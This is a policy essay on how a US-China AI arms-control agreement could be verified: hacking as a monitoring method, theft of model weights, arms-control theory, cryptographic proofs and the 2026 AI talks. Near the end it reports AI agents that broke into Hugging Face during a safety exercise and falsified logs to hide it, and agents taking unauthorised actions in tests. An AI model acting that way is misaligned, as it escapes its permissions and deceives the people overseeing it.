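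If the treaty left "national technical means" (NTM) undefined, the Californian company would delete the program as it would today. Beijing could hint that the program was NTM without having to defend the claim, and Washington could reject it. General international law would determine whether the hacking was legal. An article summarised in Arms Control Law's *Symposium on my cyber operations book* reached the same conclusion about cyber operations against nuclear programmes such as Iran's. It considered whether they could be countermeasures, which are otherwise illegal acts taken in response to another state's breach. That defence would not help Beijing much in the Californian case, because its hackers were trying to find out whether a breach had occurred.

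A treaty that did not mention hacking would leave the dilemma about where it is now, except that each government could also accuse the other of concealment whenever a company improved its security. Excluding hacking looks like the best of the three options. It would let a company defend itself without putting its government in breach of the treaty, though it would not stop the hacking.

### What an intruder can carry away

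A hacker who breaks into an AI laboratory's network to monitor it can also steal the model, whereas a satellite photographing a missile silo cannot steal the missile. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), an article about new technology and arms control, suggests judging a monitoring method partly by how far it allows demonstrable control over information. Satellites do reasonably well on this test because a roof blocks their view, but a hacker inside a laboratory's network is limited mainly by orders that the laboratory cannot see.

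A model's weights would be very valuable to a thief. RAND (2024) studied how to protect them and interviewed 32 experts on national security, information security and AI. It explains that the weights contain the results of all the computation, data and algorithms that went into a model. A thief would still need enough chips to run the model, as well as its architecture (the structure the weights fit into), which might be possible to infer from the weights.

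GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, and RAND put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. A thief could therefore generate more than 15 trillion tokens for what the owner spent on training. These are 2024 figures for an old model, but training a model still costs far more than using a stolen one.

Methods are easier to steal than weights. The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, so a company has some chance of noticing when someone copies them out. RAND points out that an architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and that many more people need to know it.

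An AI laboratory resembles the Manhattan Project more than it resembles a missile field. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, spies passed about 10,000 pages of technical material from the project to the Soviet Union. Two of them separately supplied the design of the plutonium bomb, which reassured the Soviets that it was not American disinformation, and they copied it for their first test. The essay argues that the Soviets would have built a bomb within a few years anyway, and that spies cannot easily pass on tacit knowledge, such as a good researcher's sense of which problems are worth pursuing.

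Stolen weights would be more immediately useful than the stolen bomb design was, because a thief with the weights and enough chips has a working model, while the Soviets still had to build reactors and produce plutonium before they had a weapon. No arms treaty ever protected Klaus Fuchs, a physicist and one of the most important spies in the Manhattan Project, but a clause that protected hackers inside AI laboratories would come close to protecting someone like him.

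### Security or concealment

RAND argues that AI companies need far stronger protection than they were on course to have, and suggests that staff work with the weights only through interfaces that make copying difficult. Scher and colleagues themselves list better security for AI projects among the things governments could do today. But if hacking counts as NTM, a company that encrypts its weights or disconnects its training cluster from the internet deliberately impedes NTM, and the SALT II dispute over encrypted telemetry could be repeated at every AI company. Without the 1972 exemption for existing practices, a government could not defend these measures by replying that the company had always used them.

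Excluding hacking from NTM removes most of the conflict between security and monitoring, but some would remain. A company might put a roof over its cooling units to protect them from drones, or shield a building to stop outsiders from picking up stray radio signals from its computers. These are sensible precautions, but they also make monitoring by satellites and radio receivers harder.

A narrower rule would apply only to the facts a country had agreed to show, which it could not hide. In an agreement about compute, these might be the location of every site above a certain size, the number and type of its chips, its power supply, and the size of each large training run. Companies could hide everything else however they liked.

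This rule gives sensible answers in most cases. Encrypting model weights would be allowed, since the weights reveal none of the agreed facts. A company could cut its training cluster off from the internet if it reported the size of its runs another way, such as in a signed record. It could put a roof over its cooling units if it accepted a power meter in exchange. Disguising a data centre as a warehouse would clearly break the rule.

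Records of training runs would be harder. A log that proves the size of a run may also show how many chips worked together and for how long, from which a rival could learn something about the developer's methods. The developer would want to release only the total and let inspectors check samples on site.

The rule would also avoid the worst feature of SALT II, under which complaining about encryption revealed the accuser's own secrets. The two sides would agree beforehand on what each must be able to establish, so a complaint would only have to name the fact that the accuser could not establish.

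A rule against hiding agreed facts can reconcile monitoring with security if an agreement limits only hardware and large training runs, but probably not if it also restricts research, as the Scher draft does. To show that its staff were not developing better algorithms, a laboratory would have to open the code and notes that its security is meant to protect, so the agreed facts and the secrets would be largely the same.

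### What a rival would still want to know

Even an agreement that worked perfectly at declared sites could miss undeclared ones. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find a data centre with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s. They say it is unclear whether one with 1,000 could be found, and expect one with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. By their calculations, 1,000 H100s could reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, such a site would need only about 1.5 megawatts, which an ordinary industrial building might use. They also estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, so nobody could be sure that a register was complete. A hacker who read the emails of a chip dealer or a construction company might find a site that satellites had missed.

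Algorithms would remain hidden even at declared sites. Wasil and colleagues accept that their version of national technical means has limited ability to detect violations in software. The draft cites an estimate that a single invention, the transformer architecture behind modern chatbots, cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2. If a developer secretly made another such advance, a training run at the legal limit would look normal in its chips, power and declared size, but it would match one of about 7 × 10^24 FLOP using the old methods, more than the draft's estimate for DeepSeek-R1.

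Scher and colleagues would address this through interviews and by placing American and Chinese auditors inside high-risk organisations. They estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical researchers, so it may be possible to keep track of many of them. But an auditor who can recognise a forbidden algorithm can also remember it. Baker quotes a historian of the IAEA as writing that states feared, and still fear, industrial espionage by its inspectors. The agency responded with elaborate confidentiality rules, and Japan pressed for especially strict ones.

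Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI program could inspect a facility by analysing its code and commands on site and reporting only whether it was creating a destabilising model. This is probably the most promising way to learn about algorithms without stealing them, though they admit that it is speculative. Each government would also have to trust a program that the other might have found a way to fool.

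Governments would also learn little about a model's capabilities from declarations. The Scher draft would let the technical body test declared models and give governments a summary. A simpler agreement limited to chips and training runs would provide no test results, and a government that wanted them would have to wait for a model's release or hack its developer.

Intentions would be at least as hard to discover. Under the draft, a country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and give up or disable its large groups of chips. A government that planned to break out would be unlikely to announce it, and the evidence would be in its leaders' messages. The Cold War treaties never gave the parties a way to learn each other's intentions.

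The monitoring system would give states a reason to spy. Scher and Thiergart assume that a state might spend billions of dollars to evade verification. A government facing such an opponent would want information that did not come through the agreed devices, if only to check that nobody had tampered with them. The technical body would also be a tempting target, because it would hold a list of the world's large groups of AI chips, along with code and perhaps models from many developers.

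Theft and sabotage would remain motives for hacking even if monitoring removed uncertainty. Slayton pointed out the motive of theft, and strict limits on compute would make efficient algorithms even more worth stealing. Sabotage requires access before a crisis, however much the rival has agreed to show. Under a clause like Article XII, a government could describe that access as preparation to enforce the treaty.

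## 2026: whether the United States and China would accept being watched

Rivals rarely agree to limit their weapons, even though both could save money by doing so. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute this to the monitoring that such agreements need. Monitoring good enough to reveal cheating may also reveal other things that an enemy could exploit.

### How much monitoring is enough, and how much is too much

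Coe and Vaynman model bargaining between two states, one of which can arm in secret. The other watches it and can respond by arming too, imposing sanctions or attacking. In an appendix, they show that the main results still hold when both states can arm.

In this model, an agreement has to meet two requirements. The transparency requirement sets a floor on monitoring, which must make detection likely enough that the other state would rather comply than cheat. The floor rises if cheating could succeed quickly or if the weapon would greatly shift the balance of power. The security requirement sets a ceiling on monitoring, because the watcher must not learn so much that it would do better by exploiting the information in a war or an arms race than by keeping the agreement. An agreement that relies on cooperation is possible only if the floor is no higher than the ceiling.

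A much simpler version shows how this works. Let p be the chance that the watcher detects cheating. Suppose cheating gains a state G if nobody notices and costs it L if somebody does. The state will comply if (1 − p) × G is no more than p × L, so p must be at least G / (G + L). Suppose also that the agreement is worth V to the watcher, and that full access would give it information worth E in a conflict, with partial access giving a proportional share. The watcher will keep the agreement if p × E is no more than V. Together these give:

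G / (G + L) ≤ p ≤ V / E

With invented values of 30 for G, 20 for L, 20 for V and 25 for E, the floor is 60% and the ceiling is 80%, so monitoring that catches cheating 70% of the time would suit both sides. If the monitored site also houses secret military work, E might be 50. The ceiling then falls to 40%, and no level of monitoring satisfies both sides. They could still reach an agreement by revealing less or by increasing the penalty for cheating. Raising L to 45, for example, would lower the floor to 40%, equal to the ceiling.

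Coe and Vaynman prove that if monitoring revealed nothing except whether a state was cheating, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting the weapon, because the two states could make the monitoring perfect. This ought to encourage people who fear that a lead in AI would be decisive. But the model treats arming as a pure cost, while AI companies expect to profit from their AI systems. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge a similar gap in a footnote about the years between the world wars. A ban on all motor vehicles would have been easier to verify than a ban on military vehicles alone, but their model ignores what it would have cost the civilian economy.

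If satellites and spies already raise p above the floor, the two sides do not need to cooperate on monitoring. Coe and Vaynman include recruited agents and intercepted messages among the methods that can do this, so covert collection sometimes makes an agreement possible. If AI laboratories became impossible to hack and nothing replaced the information hackers had been collecting, an agreement could become harder to reach.

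### Iraq, the interwar navies and the superpowers

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but its officials kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting himself. The United States was backing attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The office that had hidden the weapons also ran his personal security, so inspectors could hardly investigate the concealment without learning how he was protected. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003. American officials could just as easily misread a Chinese refusal to let monitors into a data centre.

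Between the world wars, the great powers could limit large warships without inspections because the ships were enormous and shipyards built them in the open over several years, so spies and newspapers could follow the work. The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces, because a factory that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to bombers. Intrusive inspections could have dealt with this, as the Allies had shown in defeated Germany, but the British government feared that inspectors would discover how few military supplies it had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". A government that is behind in AI chips might have the same reason to keep monitors out.

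Coe and Vaynman compare a Cold War proposal to freeze missiles, which failed in 1964, with the similar SALT talks, which succeeded a few years later. They attribute the difference to better satellites. That is probably part of the reason, but the Soviet Union had also built hundreds of missiles in the meantime and had less to lose from a freeze.

The INF Treaty became possible after both sides reassessed the risks of inspection. The Americans narrowed their demands and found a sensor that could identify a banned missile at the factory gate without revealing the details of permitted ones. Soviet leaders decided that their generals had resisted inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The minimum inspection needed to verify compliance had stayed roughly the same, but both sides now thought they could safely accept more.

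The arms races in these cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries, so the problem is common. The theory explains less about why a government wants an agreement. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), by John Maurer, argues that the Nixon administration wanted the ABM Treaty to serve disarmament, stability and American advantage at once.

### Where AI data centres fall

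Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have studied why some technologies are easier to control than others, and Daley uses their work in his commentary on AI. They rate each technology on two scales. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and when it is low, a state needs more intrusive monitoring to detect cheating. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. If it is used everywhere, inspectors who come to check one thing will see many others, which lowers the model's ceiling on how much monitoring a state will accept.

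Vaynman and Volpe rated 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. A few of them show the pattern:

| Technology | Military use easy to tell from civilian? | How widely used | What states agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles in silos | Yes | Narrowly | Limits that satellites could check |
| Large warships between the wars | Yes | Widely, as part of shipping | Limits that spies and newspapers could check |
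| Nuclear fuel plants | No | Narrowly | Civilian use only, with intrusive inspections |
| Cyber weapons | No | Widely | No limits |

The nuclear case shows why integration matters. An inspector in a nuclear power station would learn little about the West German army. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors from the IAEA would steal industrial secrets about nuclear technology, but did not mention a risk to other secrets.

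When the superpowers discussed banning anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, the Soviets repeatedly asked that the ban cover the American space shuttle, which could in principle have interfered with a satellite. The Americans refused, but struggled to prove that the shuttle was harmless.

Vaynman and Volpe group AI with cyber weapons and expect attempts to control it to fail. They argue that military AI will probably look like civilian AI from outside, and that its purpose will be hidden in code that no government wants to show. That seems right for AI software, but data centres are easier to monitor. The largest ones are easy to recognise, though nobody outside can tell whether a bank or an army is using the chips. An agreement could avoid this problem by covering every large training run, whatever its purpose.

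An AI agreement could not easily avoid the integration problem. Daley points out that one cluster of chips may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. AI data centres are rather like the warships of the 1920s if an agreement only counts buildings and chips, but closer to cyber weapons if it has to establish what the chips compute.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments regulate how states use such technologies instead of which ones they possess. The drawback is that a violation becomes visible only after the damage is done.

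### What a rival could infer from the reports

Daley considers a modest agreement in which the United States and China would each declare training runs above a certain size in advance, and undeclared runs above that size would be forbidden. Both could continue developing AI, and each would get some warning of what the other was doing. He thinks this could appeal to both governments only if neither expected a temporary lead to become permanent. A government that expected a permanent lead would have little reason to give its rival advance warning.

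Even this agreement would reveal more than the declarations contain. A series of signed totals from a laboratory's chips might show how often it runs experiments. Records of chip failures might show how reliable a country's computing is. If analysts combined either with power use, satellite images, job advertisements and research papers, they might work out when the next model was due or how quickly the country could mobilise its computing in a crisis. They could also store the data and analyse it again with better AI, so a cautious government would have to consider what its rival could learn from it in ten years as well as today.

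AI that is better at spotting an undeclared run is also better at drawing these unwanted inferences. Daley describes a feedback loop. A government that worries about what its data reveals provides less of it, and its rival, now less certain about compliance, asks for more access, which increases the first government's worry. Better monitoring technology can therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

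Better analysis could plausibly wreck an agreement, but Daley gives no case in which it did, and better sensors helped in the INF talks. A rival can also buy satellite images and read job advertisements without any agreement, so a declaration reveals only what the rival couldn't learn from such sources. That could still be a lot for a company that publishes little.

Daley's remedy, which he calls filterability, is for the monitoring system to separate the fact that the rival needs from everything else and let the monitored side check what the system collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have tested ways to limit disclosure in six narrow tasks, but Daley doubts that this shows much about a determined state. He also wants American and Chinese specialists to test monitoring methods before their governments take firm positions. The precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent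 two decades developing ideas that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty later used. AI is developing too fast for such a long process, so he suggests short rounds of testing that might begin unofficially.

### Who decides what is adequate

Engineers can estimate how likely a system is to detect a violation, but they cannot say what likelihood is enough. In 1963 the superpowers were disagreeing about what was enough when they argued over three or seven inspections. Gallagher (1990), in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, found that governments settled on verification arrangements when the important people at home and abroad wanted an agreement and believed verification could work without too many drawbacks. Talks failed partly because each superpower treated verification as a contest, which increased the pressure to cheat or spy, and partly because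 opponents of arms control deliberately made the technical problems harder to solve.

*The politics of verification* (Van Der Vink and Paine, 1993) describes a later example. Between 1982 and 1990, the United States and the Soviet Union renegotiated the verification of two nuclear testing treaties that they had respected since 1977 without ratifying them. The talks produced new procedures and changed attitudes towards Soviet compliance, but they also showed how people can misuse technical arguments to advance a political agenda.

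An AI agreement would offer plenty of opportunities for this. Suppose, to invent some figures, that engineers estimate a monitoring system has a 90% chance of detecting an undeclared run of 10^26 FLOP within a month, but only a 30% chance of detecting one of 10^24. A senator who wanted the treaty could correctly cite those estimates to argue that the system would catch the runs that matter, and an opponent could correctly cite them to argue that it would miss most smaller violations. Daley expects some demands for better detection to expose real defects and others to be attempts to kill the agreement.

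Coe and Vaynman accept that domestic politics complicates arms control, but they think domestic opponents can block agreements only because intrusive monitoring is usually dangerous. If it were safe, a government could give its hawks as much monitoring as they wanted. This assumes that the hawks would then accept an agreement, whereas the opponents of arms control whom Gallagher describes would presumably have found another objection.

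Gallagher recommended that governments make more verification decisions jointly and design verification to reassure honest parties as well as deter cheats. Joint decisions depend on good relations, but SIPRI's *The politics of verification*, written in the 1980s, observed that détente can turn into confrontation almost overnight, while technical problems stay solved. New START had good inspection procedures, but it still expired in February.

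### Ways to disclose less

Some researchers think that cryptography can largely remove the conflict between monitoring and secrecy. Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, describes the basic idea. One government runs an agreed program on its private data and shows the other only the result and evidence that it used the right program and the right data. For example, the program might read a laboratory's training logs and report only whether any run exceeded 10^26 FLOP.

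According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, verification is already possible on a limited scale for work that is not very sensitive, using security features in Nvidia's recent chips. Verifying the most secret work would require serious investment in data-centre security and verification equipment. The Oxford Martin School's 2025 report *Verification for International AI Governance* deliberately made pessimistic technical and political assumptions, and still concluded that governments could probably verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

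Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* argues that verification technologies could let both countries control the pace of automated AI development without relying on naive trust. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that some information isn't worth protecting. Most leading companies in both countries probably already understand how compute, data and model design affect capabilities in general, so sharing industry-wide figures on these should not change the balance between the countries, though this argument does not cover an individual company's methods.

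If these proposals work, they reduce E in the simplified inequality and so raise the ceiling. They would do nothing about undeclared sites, though, and the rival would still have to trust that the logs were genuine. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, acknowledges that legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes may block an agreement before technical problems do. It leaves open how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

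Coe and Vaynman suggest a third party that would have full access but report only whether each side was complying. This would remove the conflict if both sides trusted the third party. However, Iraq's experience suggests that a rival may infiltrate it. Chayes (2021), in *Arms control and verification*, also notes that relying on an international organisation to verify the nuclear non-proliferation treaty raised doubts about the organisation's objectivity and competence.

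### The conditions of 1972 and 2026

The superpowers were roughly equal in 1972, when the Soviet Union had more missile launchers and the United States had more warheads. Today the United States has a clear lead in AI chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was probably many years behind, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He had an interest in saying so because he was defending American chip restrictions. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to the American broadcaster VOA.

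This makes limits on compute unattractive to both. Washington would worry about losing its lead, and Beijing about being kept behind. Cankaya and colleagues quote Vice President JD Vance as unsure whether the United States would pause dangerous AI development, because China might not pause too. Verification could answer his doubt about China, but it could not make a government willing to give up a lead it wanted to keep. An agreement that only provided warning would require less of both sides.

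Each superpower could also watch the other fairly well in 1972 because, as Chayes notes, nuclear systems were large and fixed. The United States and China both have good satellites now, but China publishes much less, so it would give up more secrecy by making declarations. Coe and Vaynman found the same imbalance in the Cold War, when the more open United States favoured inspections and the Soviet Union resisted them. They expect two open societies to reach agreements more easily than a pair that includes a closed one.

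China accepts some foreign inspectors. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how AI treaties might fail in China, points out that the IAEA inspects civilian nuclear sites there alongside Chinese regulators, and suggests this could be a useful precedent. This is encouraging, but those inspectors are unlikely to see much that would help an enemy in a war.

In 1972 each government owned the weapons it had agreed to limit and could order its officers to leave silos uncovered. Most American data centres, however, belong to private companies, as do the secrets inside them. When Congress implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998, it required the government to obtain a warrant if a private company refused to admit inspectors, and it would probably insist on something similar for AI. Coe and Vaynman think civilian ownership usually makes inspections safer, because ordinary companies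 hold few military secrets. AI laboratories are an exception, since their methods are valuable to a rival state and some also work for the military.

Domestic politics may matter as well. Vaynman's book *Enemies in Agreement* argues that uncertainty from a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*. There is little sign of this in the present talks.

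On most of these points, monitoring was easier to accept in 1972. The main advantage in 2026 is that the two governments share a new worry about AI systems that act without permission. VOA cites nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide it. Neither government would want a similar break-in at a hospital or a missile base to be mistaken for an attack by the other.

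### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The current talks began with a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* reported that Beijing had announced a dialogue on AI as a formal result of the summit, while Washington had issued no matching statement. On 21 September, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua in China Daily, described "candid, in-depth and constructive" exchanges during trade talks. American officials had proposed a way for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security.

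Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping met in Washington later that week. On 26 September, both governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a round of talks in November (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). Their accounts differed in tone. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The Chinese statement said that the two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI" and that AI must stay under human control.

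The governments have not said publicly what will count as an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. He said each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree when to notify each other. He also thought the channel would last only if it protected sensitive information. The conflict that Coe and Vaynman describe applies even to a telephone call about an accident, because a government that explains what went wrong may reveal what its system can do.

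On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He added that they should have "no illusions" about their differences. Six days later, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad.

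Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The Chinese account was vaguer. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xinhua reported that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control.

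This understanding limits behaviour rather than technology, much as Vaynman and Volpe recommend. It would be very hard to verify, because a satellite might photograph a missile launch but could not show whether an officer had considered the order or merely approved what a program suggested. The terms "major" and "involved" are also open to wide interpretation.

Neither government has announced any verification for what they agreed in September or November. War on the Rocks (2026), an American publication on defence policy, compares the September arrangements with confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and avoid accidents. The best-known example is the hotline that the superpowers set up in 1963 and used during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. In October 2016 President Obama used the same system to warn Putin about interference in the American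 election. The superpowers' 1972 agreement on incidents at sea is another example. Such measures require little of either side, so they are easy to agree to and easy to abandon.

Some Americans want the dialogue to go further. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to prepare for an internationally coordinated slowdown of automated AI research. In August the policy institute IFP recommended that Washington use the talks with China to develop joint guidelines on rapid advances in AI and prepare ways to verify them.

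### Chinese positions and a joint paper

Chinese officials say more about the dangers of AI than about monitoring it. According to War on the Rocks, a 2021 Chinese position paper warned that military uses of AI could cause strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts, and Beijing also regards AI as a threat to the Communist Party's security. A government that worries about its own survival may accept little monitoring, as Saddam did. China's internet regulator has also summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its chips.

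Chinese scholars are more willing to discuss proof. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026), published by the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University, begins with a British report of 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents in controlled tests. The example is convenient for a Chinese author because the agents used models from two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. Another CISS article urges both governments to move quickly and argues that the leaders of Chinese and Western laboratories are beginning to agree on AI safety. Scholars at a leading Beijing university do not speak for the government, but their articles suggest that the subject can be raised in China.

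Chinese and Western scholars have now co-written work on verification. On 24 November 2026, the Safe AI Forum, which organises meetings between Chinese and Western AI scientists, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). Its twelve authors include Lu Chuanying and Wang Dong on the Chinese side, and Jeffrey Ding and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on the Western side. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* argues that verification would let each country pursue shared safety commitments with more confidence that the other was keeping them, which could widen the range of risks on which they cooperate.

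The paper draws lessons from past cooperation and then discusses how governments could turn broad goals into verifiable claims. The declarations of September and November show why this step matters, because nobody can verify that "AI remains under human control". As a hypothetical example, an inspector might be able to check the narrower claim that no company released a model above a certain size before it had passed an agreed test.

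Shih and colleagues describe three complementary approaches to checking such claims, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. These seem to correspond roughly to methods that other researchers have proposed separately. Oversight would rely on people such as auditors and inspectors, proof on signed or cryptographic records, and infrastructure on chips and data centres. Each could make up for weaknesses in the others. An auditor might notice that a company's records omitted a building, for instance, while the company would find it harder to alter a signed record than to persuade an auditor.

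The paper also discusses how the two countries could develop verification methods that both would trust. This resembles the joint testing Daley recommends and would address Gallagher's complaint that each superpower designed verification with only its own suspicions in mind.

Shih and colleagues say that some of the methods are more mature than others, and that finding arrangements both countries could accept will require more research, testing, and discussions with officials and companies. They present the work as preparation for more capable AI systems, which may require more ambitious measures than the two governments are considering now.
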